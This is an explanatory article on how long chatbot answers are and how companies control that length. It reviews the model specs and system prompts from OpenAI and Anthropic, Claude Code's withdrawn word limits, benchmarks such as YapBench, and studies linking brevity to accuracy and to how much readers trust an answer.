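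In that section, OpenAI (2024) gave reasons for both longer and shorter answers. A model should give thorough answers that teach the user something, do tedious work without complaint, and produce something ready to use, such as a complete email. It should also stay within its output limit and avoid uninformative or repetitive text, which wastes the user's time and the developer's money. OpenAI set no target length and no general rule for weighing these reasons. The closest it came to such a rule was telling models to comply with most requests even if they require a long response.

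This guidance clearly rules out the 38 words of repetition in the long egg answer. It is less helpful for deciding whether to keep the 46 words about egg size, temperature and altitude, because only some readers will learn something from them.

The draft also treated output for software differently from answers for people. If a developer marked a conversation as non-interactive, the model was supposed to output exactly what the request called for and nothing else. A program that pastes the output straight into a code file can't skip a friendly introduction the way a person can.

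In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) kept almost the same list of reasons and illustrated them with sample answers. In one example, a user asks for every week between 27 November 2023 and 4 May 2024. The model should list them all, and telling the user to try a date calculator instead counts as a violation. (The sample answer gets the last week wrong. It starts on "Mon 4/28", which was a Sunday.)

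In another example, a user wants to rename the variables in a file that is too long for the output limit. The model should explain the limit, edit the first part and offer to continue. It should not refuse, run out of tokens mid-line, or send an abridged file with gaps for the user to fill in. In late 2023, a few months before the first draft, users called GPT-4 lazy for returning incomplete code. The rule may have come from those complaints, or it may have other origins.

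OpenAI also warned against padding. A model should not repeat large parts of the request or information it has already given. It should apologise only once, avoid reminding people that it is an AI, and leave out disclaimers and excessive hedging such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution". By this standard, the egg answer should not include the sentence about how stoves and pans vary. The warning about runny yolks is harder to judge because it matters a great deal to a few readers.

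For voice conversations, OpenAI asked for answers of a reasonable length to listen to. When a user asks how similar humans and chimpanzees are, the approved sample answer is 47 words long. The rejected one is 74 words long and ends by asking what the user likes best about chimpanzees. OpenAI objected to that question and to the answer's unconversational style. But when a user asks for the causes of the First World War in detail, the approved spoken answer is several paragraphs long.

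The length guidance has the lowest level of authority in the Spec. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally *guidelines* such as this one, which context alone can override. A developer can therefore replace the default with a single sentence, and a user may be able to change it without mentioning length. OpenAI said it had such defaults because they make a model's behaviour more predictable, although in theory the model could work out from general principles whether a request for code also calls for an explanation.

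### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also retired most of the detailed style guidance, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. Some stronger defaults remain, such as approaching questions objectively.

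The published summaries describe the style guidance as a whole, so they don't show how much of the advice on length survived. The term "style guidance" also covered more than layout and word choice. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and objected that OpenAI had removed principles such as "be curious" and "love humanity" in the name of deleting style guidance.

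KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes new rules for how a model learns and applies users' preferences. A request made in one situation should not become a lasting preference unless the user says so, and a preference that the model has inferred must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. Someone who once asked for a one-line answer should therefore not get one-line answers from then on. If the model has concluded from past chats that a user likes brevity, it should still give a detailed answer when the user asks for one.

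A model's actual behaviour can differ from the intended behaviour described in the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

OpenAI also changes answer length by updating its models. On the day it published the revision, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give more concise and less flattering answers, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The update applied to Free and Go users and to people who weren't signed in. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it changed only the model ChatGPT switches to when they reach their message limit.

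This division fits the incentive to keep a free chatbot's answers short, but OpenAI may just have been correcting one model's style. Go is a paid plan, and the same update reduced flattery, which would save very little money.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several similar adjustments. In March 2026, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced teasers such as "If you want…", and in May an update to GPT-5.5 Instant brought "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". Earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini intended to improve the length of responses, less than a week after releasing it, because its monitoring had detected more content flags. The note doesn't specify whether the responses were meant to be longer or shorter, or whether the change in length caused the flags, but the withdrawal is consistent with Lamparth and colleagues' warning that correcting length can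 change other behaviour.

### Anthropic's system prompts

Anthropic can change the length of its Claude chatbot's answers by editing a sentence in the system prompt, without retraining the model, because the model processes that prompt in every conversation. Anthropic publishes these prompts, so outsiders can follow the changes. Willison (2026), for example, turned them into a dated history to compare the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

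Willison also quotes an addition to the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. The added text instructs Claude to keep its responses "focused, brief, and concise" and its caveats short, so that most of the text goes to the main answer. When asked to explain something, Claude should give a high-level summary unless the user specifically requests an in-depth explanation.

OpenAI's 2025 guidance instead leaned towards "thorough and detailed responses", although it also opposed padding. Google's developer guide for Gemini 3, which came out in late 2025, was closer to Anthropic's position. The guide described the model's answers as direct and efficient by default, and told developers who wanted a chattier model to ask for one in the prompt.

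Instructions about layout can also affect how much an answer packs into each sentence. *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Opus 5 as "terrible writers" that compress curt points into dense paragraphs. The article partly attributes this to an earlier system prompt that discouraged bullet points without giving a reason. The models dropped the bullets but kept writing as if they were still there. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic relaxed the rule, added an exception and explained that bullets make Claude seem less personal and friendly. The criticism is one writer's judgment, without a controlled comparison, but it shows why a word count can miss part of the problem, since a short answer can still take a long time to read.

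### How a word limit hurt Claude Code

Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a length limit can reduce the quality of a model's work. Claude Opus 4.7 was much wordier than its predecessor. Anthropic thought the wordiness made the model smarter on hard problems, but it also used more tokens. The company tried to reduce it through training, changes to how Claude Code displays reasoning, and the system prompt. The new prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

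Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and the limits went live with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Users were already complaining that Claude Code had become worse. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits on 20 April.

The first tests could easily have missed a loss of this size. If a model solves 70% of 500 programming tasks, the standard error of the difference in scores between two independent runs is about three percentage points, as large as the drop. Reducing that error to one point would take about 4,200 tasks per run. Running both prompts on the same tasks cancels out some of the random variation, but a small test would still be unreliable.

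The evidence against the word limits is also weaker than their quick reversal might suggest. Anthropic reports the drop on only one of the broader tests, without giving the original scores or the margin of error. It says the limits had an "outsized effect" but also that the harm arose in combination with other prompt changes. However, two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

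Anthropic doesn't explain how the limits caused the damage. One plausible explanation is that the text between tool calls helps the model work. After inspecting a file, a model may write down what it found and why it plans to change a function. It processes that note again when choosing its next step, so a 25-word limit could remove information it needs later. The limit on the final response would do less harm, because most of the work is finished by then. Testing the two limits separately would show whether this is right.

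Many of the complaints had a different cause. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The new defaults were xhigh for Opus 4.7 and high for all other models.

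For most people, the default setting matters more than the options a company provides. Users could choose high effort throughout this period, but most stayed on medium even after Anthropic added notices and a more visible selector to remind them of the option.

A third problem was unrelated to length. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. None of them affected developers who used Claude through Anthropic's programming interface.

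Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised gradual releases and longer trial periods for changes that might make the model less capable.

OpenAI had made a similar mistake with reasoning time a few months earlier. In January 2026, it shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The update accidentally shortened the Extended setting too, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. ChatGPT users apparently valued speed, while Claude Code users valued better results, possibly because ChatGPT users mostly ask questions and Claude Code users hand over long programming tasks.

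### What each control changes

Developers have several controls, and they act on different parts of the output:

| Control | Main effect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Output cap | Stops generation at a fixed number of tokens | Can cut off an unfinished answer |
| Verbosity setting | Makes the visible answer terser or fuller | Sets a tendency, with no exact length |
| Effort setting | Changes reasoning and other work | May barely change the visible answer |
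| Written instruction | Asks for a length, level of detail or format | The model may not follow it |

If a developer sets a cap of 64 tokens, the short egg answer fits, but the long one would stop near the start of its third paragraph, at roughly "A larger egg needs a". The reader would still get both cooking times because they come early. If an answer put its conclusion last, the same cap could cut that conclusion off.

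A model can plan around a cap only if it is told about it. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI wrote that it would inform the model whenever a developer set a cap other than the default. The model could then shorten its answer or split it into parts, as in the example of the long file. OpenAI described support for this as still in development, so developers can't assume every model will adjust this way. It is safer to request a short answer in the prompt and set the cap well above the expected length, as protection against runaway output.

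OpenAI introduced its verbosity setting with GPT-5 in August 2025, with low, medium and high levels. Developers have reported, unofficially, that the software passes the setting to the model as text. They got GPT-5 to repeat what seemed to be hidden instructions, including a desired "oververbosity" for the final answer on a scale from 1 to 10. These reports are weak evidence, because models can garble or invent instructions when asked to repeat them, but they resemble Anthropic's official account of its effort setting, which the software writes into the prompt.

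Written instructions are the most flexible control because a developer can ask for one sentence for simple questions and a full page for a comparison of contracts. But more instructions don't always help. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that the Fable 5 models work better with a smaller system prompt. Anthropic now prefers to give these models context instead of hard prohibitions. A developer might therefore explain that people will read the answers on a phone while cooking, which, unlike a 50-word limit, also indicates which details to leave out.

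### How closely models follow a requested length

Chatbots follow requested lengths only roughly. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) added word limits to standard test requests. They set each limit to the length of the shortest answer from three leading models, so at least one of those models had already answered within it. GPT-4 Turbo still exceeded the limit almost half the time.

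The researchers then trained models to follow such limits by adding them to the requests in existing preference data. If the preferred answer in a pair was too long for the new limit and the other answer was short enough, they marked the shorter one as preferred instead. The same two answers could therefore be ranked differently depending on the limit in the request. Models trained on these pairs broke the limits much less often, which suggests that the failures came partly from ordinary preference training, where a long answer can be preferred regardless of what the user asked for.

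An upper limit is easier to meet than an exact length, because any answer under the limit meets it. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested 26 models on requests for 16 to 8,192 words. Most followed the short requests reasonably well but became much less accurate beyond a certain length. Similarly, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote no more when asked for 8,000 tokens than when asked for 4,000.

Meeting an exact word count is difficult for a model partly because it writes in tokens rather than words. To produce exactly 200 words, it has to track how many words its tokens have formed and reach a natural ending at the 200th. A reasoning model can draft the text and count the words before it answers, but that may take far more tokens than the answer. A developer who needs an exact length can have ordinary software count the words and send the text back to the model for revision.

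A request can also lose its effect as a conversation continues. Under the 2025 Spec, this would usually be a failure, because a user's instruction remains in force until a later one contradicts or replaces it, and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. But the model predicts its next answer from text that includes those messages, so several long ones may make the next one longer. An easy remedy to try is repeating the request, which puts it close to the new answer again.

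### What users can do

The simplest way for a user to set the length is to state it in the request. In the published system prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic allows Claude to advise people to specify a length or format and to give both good and bad examples. Anthropic gave Fable 5 nearly the same instruction. The tests of word limits suggest that a modest request, such as "under 100 words", will often work, but the answer's length needs checking if the limit matters.

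Describing the content may work better than setting a word count. For a question about boiling eggs, "Give me only the times for soft and hard" specifies what to include and makes it clear when the answer is complete. "Answer in 20 words" doesn't specify what to cut, so the model could drop one of the times to make room for a remark about altitude. Users who want a long answer can list the points it should cover.

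Giving the model an example can be easier than describing the length and style wanted. However, Shihipar said that examples tend to constrain the newest Claude models, because the models are more imaginative than the examples they receive. This is a drawback for creative work but may suit a weekly report with a fixed format. These remarks come from Anthropic's experience with Claude Code, and a controlled test on ordinary chats might give different results.

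Standing preferences, such as ChatGPT's custom instructions, save the user from repeating a request in every conversation. Stating a preference this way is also clearer than leaving the model to infer it, especially under the new rule against treating one-off requests as permanent. But a general instruction to be brief also applies to questions that need a long answer. An instruction such as "Be brief unless I ask about health or money" partly avoids this problem.

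ChatGPT's Personalization menu also lets users choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. A style may change answer length as a side effect, but OpenAI's release notes include no figures for this. The thinking-level control mainly affects how long the model reasons, so it is a poor substitute for a request about length. Of all these options, explicit word limits have the best experimental support, though models often exceeded them even in those tests.

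## How long the answers of deployed models are

Chatbots differ a great deal in how much they write when nobody asks for a particular length, and the difference is hard to measure. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Artificial Analysis rates that model "very verbose". The model produced 275 million output tokens on the company's Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 72.8 million for models in the same price range. Yet in another of the company's tests, Fable 5.2's answers to ordinary questions were 43% shorter than its predecessor's.

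The two results are compatible because the first also counts reasoning and commands to tools, and was measured at the model's highest effort setting. Counting only the visible answer removes the reasoning and commands, but average length still depends on what people ask. If people use one model for essays and another for quick facts, the first will have the higher average, even if both would answer any given question at the same length. A fair comparison therefore requires asking every model the same questions. Measuring how much of an answer is unnecessary also requires a standard for how much text each question needs.

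### How YapBench measures surplus text

In YapBench, a test released in January 2026, that standard is the minimal sufficient answer. Borisov and colleagues wrote one for each of 304 English requests, all of which a few words or a single line can satisfy:

- 60 are unclear or nearly empty messages, such as "help", a row of dots or the number 42. The minimal answer asks what the user means or simply acknowledges the message.
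- 126 are factual questions with one fixed answer.
- 118 ask for a single line of code or a single command, such as one that counts the lines in a file.

The score for each answer is its surplus in characters:

surplus = max(0, answer length − length of the minimal sufficient answer)

One question is which planet is the largest in the solar system, and the minimal sufficient answer, "Jupiter", has seven characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave that one word and scored zero. A plain sentence, "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter.", has 50 characters and would score 43. Gemini 3 Pro added three facts about the planet's size, which made roughly 280 surplus characters. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about 600 characters, including four labelled facts and a closing sentence calling Jupiter the "undisputed king" of the planets.

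For answers this short, subtracting the minimal answer's length works better than dividing by it. If the minimal answer is "0", a reply of "0 °C" is four times as long but only three characters longer, and nobody would call it wordy. The maximum in the formula gives an answer shorter than the minimal one a score of zero instead of a bonus.

For each model, the researchers take the median surplus in each of the three categories and call the average of these medians the YapIndex. Each category counts equally, however many requests it contains. GPT-5.2 had medians of 190, 49.5 and 21, so its YapIndex is 86.8.

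Medians keep a few enormous answers from dominating the score, but they also hide those answers. A model that answered 60% of the factual questions with one word and each of the rest with an essay would have a median surplus of zero. Borisov and colleagues recommend reporting percentiles as well, because occasional very long answers may bother users most.

The formula treats everything beyond the minimal answer as surplus. It would give the longer of the two egg answers a score of just over 1,000 characters. About 240 of those characters are advice on size, temperature, altitude and when to start the timer, which some cooks need, but they count the same as the pleasantries. YapBench mostly avoids this problem by leaving out questions like the egg one. The researchers rewrote or removed requests if reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer.

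ConCISE, a measure that Borisov and colleagues describe, does not need a minimal answer for comparison. One model shortens the answer in several ways, another checks that the meaning and the names survive, and the text that can be removed counts as redundant. This could work for open-ended questions, but it measures something different from length beyond a minimal answer. DeepSeek's answer about Jupiter might score as fairly concise even though the user had asked for one word, because every fact in it carries some meaning and a shortened version would have to keep them all.

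### The YapBench results

Borisov and colleagues report 76 scores for 62 models, 14 of which they tested both with and without reasoning. Reasoning made no consistent difference. The median score was about 274 characters more than needed, or some 45 words. The table lists eight OpenAI models in order of release, followed by models from other companies, all with reasoning off where that was an option.

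| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.5 | 63 | 616 | 252.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 328 | 168.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 214 | 44 | 77.5 | 111.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
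| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| Grok 4 | 129 | 248 | 2 | 126.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 231 | 125 | 643.5 | 333.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, had the lowest score. Almost 90% of its lead over GPT-5.2 comes from the unclear messages, so the lead matters less than it appears from the index. In reply to the message "42", GPT-5.2 mentioned the joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and asked for context in case the user meant something else. Most of that reply is surplus under YapBench's rules, but it is a sensible guess. Gemini 3 Flash gave a much longer answer to the same message, covering the atomic number of molybdenum, a baseball player's shirt and the angle at which rainbows appear.

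On factual questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each had a median surplus of about 50 characters, roughly the difference between a full sentence and a one-word answer. Few readers would mind this, but DeepSeek-V3.2's median surplus of 303 characters is harder to defend, and its worst answers were far longer. When asked who discovered penicillin, it called the question excellent and gave a history of the drug in more than 300 words.

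Requests for one line of code produced the largest surplus in 50 of the 76 sets of scores. When asked for the Git command that shows the state of a project's files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command, explained what it displays, added sample output and listed several variants. The request described the command so precisely that the user probably just needed a reminder, though a beginner might welcome the extra detail. Grok 4 had a median surplus of two characters in this category, so a capable model can supply only the line.

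The researchers also compared the scores with release dates for 57 models and found a weak upward trend, with a correlation of 0.21. They take this as a sign that surplus text tends to increase over time. The evidence is thin, since release date would explain only about 4% of the variation between models. With no real trend, 57 unrelated models would still show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, roughly one time in nine. Many of the models are also closely related, which weakens the evidence further.

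A single straight line also hides differences between companies. OpenAI's scores rose steeply up to GPT-4 Turbo and have mostly fallen since. GPT-5 nearly stopped adding extra text to its answers to one-line commands, but it wrote far more than GPT-4.1 in reply to unclear messages. The scores of the Chinese company Z.ai fell from 1,427 with GLM-4.5 to 931 with GLM-4.6 and 66 with GLM-4.7. Between versions 2.5 and 3, Google's Pro model became less wordy (from 540 to 226), while its Flash model became wordier (from 211 to 339).

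Swings this large between successive versions fit better with the idea that length depends on choices in each round of training than with a general drift towards longer answers or growing ability. Borisov and colleagues also interpret their results as the effect of training choices, though the scores can't show which ones.

### What YapBench can't show

The test's most important limit is that its questions are easy. A model that answers one with just "Jupiter" may still ramble about a tenancy dispute or answer a medical question too briefly. Borisov and colleagues plan to add requests for which detail is useful, so that excessive brevity doesn't score well. The test also doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a model that replied to everything with a single full stop would currently get a perfect score. The researchers considered a check unnecessary because practically any chat model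 can answer the questions. Omitting it is reasonable for comparing real chatbots, but would be a serious weakness if a developer used the score as a training reward.

The minimal answers also rest on the researchers' own judgment, settled by internal review. There are small inconsistencies, such as the minimal answer for the freezing point of water, which is "0°C" in one example and "0" in another. This difference doesn't affect the ranking, but treating a bare command as the ideal reply to every coding request does, because any explanation then counts as surplus.

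The difference in score between neighbouring ranks is often smaller than the margin of error. The researchers estimated this margin by drawing a thousand new sets of requests at random from the original ones and recalculating the scores for each set. The margin is 17 characters for GPT-5.2 and 29 for Claude Opus 4.5, while their scores differ by only ten characters.

YapBench also tests models differently from how most people use them. Borisov and colleagues sent each request on its own through a service for developers, without a system prompt. In ChatGPT or the Claude app, the model also receives the company's instructions, and perhaps an earlier conversation and some saved preferences. In one example from Findeis and colleagues, the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o used more bold text and emojis than the version for developers when asked what HTTP stands for. Anthropic's instructions to be brief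 could likewise make Claude's answers shorter in its app than in YapBench.

Some models may receive a system prompt even when the tester doesn't supply one. When Olmo-3.1-32B-Think received the message "1", it repeatedly referred in its reasoning to a system prompt that gave its name and an example greeting, and replied with that greeting. The model may have invented the prompt, or the software that formats its conversations may have inserted it by default. If the software inserted it, some models in the comparison had instructions about how to reply and others had none.

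All the scores above are for models available by the end of 2025, before GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models. The researchers add newer models to an online leaderboard.

### Claude Fable 5.2's shorter answers

AA-PersonalityBench is a newer test that covers a wider range of questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as a measure of how models communicate, regardless of whether they are correct. Judges rate 30 traits, which the company combines into eight indexes, and the company also measures 21 other characteristics of the text directly. The Chinese technology publication 爱范儿 reports in *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026) that each model answers the same 900 English questions without a system prompt. The article gives results for two versions of Claude Fable.

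Fable 5.2's answers were 43% shorter than Fable 5.1's. At that rate, a 500-word answer would become one of 285 words. The judged traits changed as well. The percentiles show where each version ranks among the tested models:

| Trait or index | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer first | 36 | 86 |
| Direct expression | 60 | 86 |
| Information richness (index) | 96 | 47 |
| Information density | 100 | 55 |

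Fable 5.2 puts the main point first more consistently than most models do, which is clearly an improvement. But it also gives less detail. 爱范儿 describes it as less inclined to list resources or discuss fine differences between points of view.

Fable 5.2 fell from near the top of the models compared in information richness (96th percentile) to the middle (47th). A percentile gives only a rank, so this doesn't mean that its answers contain half as much information. If most models score close together on this index, a moderate loss of detail could cause a large drop in rank.

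Fable 5.2 ranks much lower on density than Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had removed only padding, the answers should have become denser, so they probably lost useful content too. This assumes that the judges took density to mean the amount of information for a given length, but they may have used the word more loosely. Without the shortest sufficient answers for comparison, the test can't show how much of the missing 43% readers needed.

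Fable 5.2's answers are shorter than Fable 5.1's and also contain fewer em dashes. Fable 5.1 used an average of 6.4 per answer, while Fable 5.2 used about one em dash per twenty answers. Shortening alone would have left between three and four per answer, so Anthropic must also have changed the model's style.

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that testers found Fable 5.2's communication clearer than that of earlier Fable models. In AA-PersonalityBench, however, Fable 5.2 had an estimated 25% chance of being judged the more natural of the two versions. Both findings can be right, since a clipped answer may be clear and still sound unnatural. According to 爱范儿, Anthropic hasn't explained which change in training removed the dashes.

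People who use Claude's own app may have noticed a drop in answer length smaller than 43%, because the system prompt for Fable 5.1 already included an instruction to be brief. AA-PersonalityBench omits that prompt, so it compares Fable 5.2 with a wordier Fable 5.1 than most app users saw. Developers who add no instructions about length would see a drop closer to 43%. Comparing both versions in the app, with their system prompts, would show how much shorter the answers became for ordinary users.

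### Conciseness in voice assistants

Character counts are an even poorer guide for spoken answers. A list of six flights may be easy to use on a screen, but a caller has to remember the first one while hearing the sixth. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges spoken replies by how much they demand of the listener, not by a fixed word limit. An AI judge rates whether the replies are short enough to follow by ear, and marks the assistant down for giving too many details or asking too many questions at once.

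The test has 213 scenarios, each a simulated phone call about airline bookings, human resources in healthcare or technical support at work. A program plays the caller and talks aloud to the voice assistant. It is given a goal, a personality and detailed rules for what to accept. In a check of 50 airline calls, seven human reviewers found that the simulated callers were realistic and kept to their goals every time. The researchers also check calls automatically and repeat those in which the simulated caller made a mistake, which happened in 12% of calls across four of the systems.

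Conciseness is one of three conditions for a good experience. A call passes only if

conciseness ≥ 0.5, progress of the conversation ≥ 0.5 and timing of the replies ≥ 0.8

The second condition is about whether the assistant moves towards a solution without repeating itself or forgetting what the caller said. The third is about whether it interrupts or leaves long silences. Accuracy has a separate set of conditions. Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 systems, and none passed on both experience and accuracy in more than half of its calls.

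That result doesn't show that voice assistants talk too much. A system that met each of the three conditions for experience in 80% of calls would meet all three in only 51%, if the failures were unrelated. It could therefore fail about half its calls while being concise in 80% of all calls, and a very concise system could fail because it responds too slowly.

The AI judges' ratings were close to those of human linguists. Agreement between them was 0.78 to 0.85 on the four measures that the researchers checked, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The callers are a weaker part of the test because they are programs, which don't lose track of a long list of options or hang up halfway through it. The test therefore relies on a judge to estimate when a reply would be too much for a person.

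## What longer and shorter answers do to accuracy and to readers

Writing out its steps can help a model reach the right result, but models also tend to write more when they are unsure. Since both can happen in the same model, comparing the lengths and scores of its answers can't show how shortening them would affect accuracy.

Long answers can be less accurate than short ones even when the extra length helps, because they may be answers to harder questions. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions briefly and gets 45 right (90%), then answers 50 hard ones at length and gets 20 right (40%). If it would get only 10 of the hard questions right when answering briefly, shortening those answers would halve its score on them.

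To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary the length while keeping the model and questions the same. They usually ask every question twice, once normally and once with an instruction to be brief. Ideally they add a third version that rewords the prompt without mentioning length, because any new wording changes some results. The position of the extra text also matters, because steps written before the final answer can affect it, but an explanation written afterwards can't unless the model revises the answer partway through.

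### Wordiness as a sign of uncertainty

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, studied how models write when they are unsure. They gave 14 models questions with reference answers of one to three words, and asked for an answer "as concisely as possible". Any answer of more than three tokens counted as verbose. On average across five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B went over the limit in 14% of its answers, GPT-4o in 29% and Mistral 7B in 54%. (The paper's headline figure of 50% for GPT-4 comes from a single set, and the average it gives for Mistral, 74%, doesn't match the five separate rates.)

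The researchers scored each answer by the share of the reference answer's words it contained, and verbose answers scored about 12 percentage points lower than the others on average. For Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers, the difference was 28 points. This scoring probably understates the gap, because a longer answer has more chances to include the right words. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku, whose verbose answers scored nine points higher on one set of questions.

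Some wordy answers seem to avoid committing to a specific answer. One model, when asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, answered "It is very large". Another, when asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the answer was bunny costumes. Other answers repeated the question or added unrequested details and formatting.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the models' uncertainty, using the probabilities that three open models assigned to their own words and the variation between repeated answers from a closed model. Uncertainty rose with answer length in all four. The researchers suggest that uncertainty can lengthen an answer by changing its first token. If a model is confident that the answer is 16.5, "16" is by far the most likely first token. If it is unsure, the probability is spread over many numbers, and a safe word such as "Average"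 may be more likely than any of them. The model then has to continue, because "Average" can't be the whole answer.

This evidence is correlational, because the verbose and concise answers mostly responded to different questions. Forcing the unsure answers to be shorter might have produced the same mistakes in fewer words. Verbosity can still be a useful warning sign. When the researchers sent questions to GPT-4o whenever Mistral 7B's answer was verbose, the share of verbose answers on the research-paper questions fell from 64% to 17%. Choosing between a cheap and an expensive model this way also gave better results than choosing at random at the same cost.

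### Brevity instructions and accuracy

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) changed the length of answers directly. The study first tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and reading comprehension. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion weights did better than models with 70 billion or more. Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four larger models, with and without an instruction to be brief. The instruction allowed 50 words for a mathematics problem, 10 for a question about a passage, and a letter plus one sentence for a multiple-choice question.

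The larger models' median output shrank from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. On the mathematics and the harder science problems, the larger models went from scoring below the small models to scoring above them. Hakim concludes that large models can produce the correct answers but introduce mistakes by writing too much.

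The 26-point rise is large, but Hakim's choice of problems probably exaggerates it. Larger models had already done badly on these problems. Because the models always picked the most likely token, the ordinary prompt would mostly reproduce the same failures, while any new wording gave the models a fresh attempt. On such problems, larger models have more room to improve and small ones have more room to get worse, and both groups changed in those directions. Testing a reworded prompt with no word limit would show how much of the rise comes from this selection.

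Unlike the ordinary prompt, the brief prompt also told the models how to present a multiple-choice answer. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice, so some of the gain may come from answers that were easier to score. This affects 68 of the 115 problems. The two reversals are also less certain than they sound because they rest on at most 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems. Hakim describes the effect on the gap between large and small models as an upper bound, partly because the experiment favoured larger models that were prone to overlong answers.

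Some of Hakim's own results show that brevity doesn't always help. On questions about a passage, the larger models fell slightly further behind the smaller ones under the brief prompt. A third prompt, which asked for only the final answer, lowered accuracy for both groups.

*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, gives stronger reason for caution. Most of the models tested produced more false information when told to be concise. AI judges graded the answers and might have preferred longer ones, so the researchers checked 50 verdicts on answers written with that instruction and 50 on answers written without it. They found three errors in each group. This gives no sign that the judges caused the result, though a sample that small could miss a moderate bias. One plausible explanation for the increase in false information is that correcting a false assumption takes more words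 than accepting it. If a user asks why eggs cook faster in the mountains, a good answer first has to explain that they cook more slowly.

Training models to be brief can also make them less accurate, as Lamparth and colleagues found on factual questions. Penalizing long hidden reasoning has had more mixed results. With the word limits in Claude Code, scores on one test were 3% lower.

These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the model leaves out. Leaving out a second explanation of a finished calculation should do no harm and may prevent a mistake, but leaving out the calculation itself, or the correction of a false premise, is likely to make the answer worse. The models in Hakim's intervention wrote their working in the visible answer. A current reasoning model can do its working before it answers, so limiting the length of its visible answer should reduce accuracy less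 than these experiments suggest.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

An answer's length also affects whether readers believe it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. They fixed the answer to each question, then had the model explain it in several ways. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version replaced the explanation with a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." At every length, the model sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure.

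In this part of the study, 179 people each saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that the model was right. They were most confident when the answer came with a long explanation, less confident when it came with a short one, and least confident when it came with none, even though the answers were the same. The evidence for both differences is strong. A real difference between long and short explanations would make the results 25 times as likely as no difference would. For short explanations compared with none, the figure is more than 100 times.

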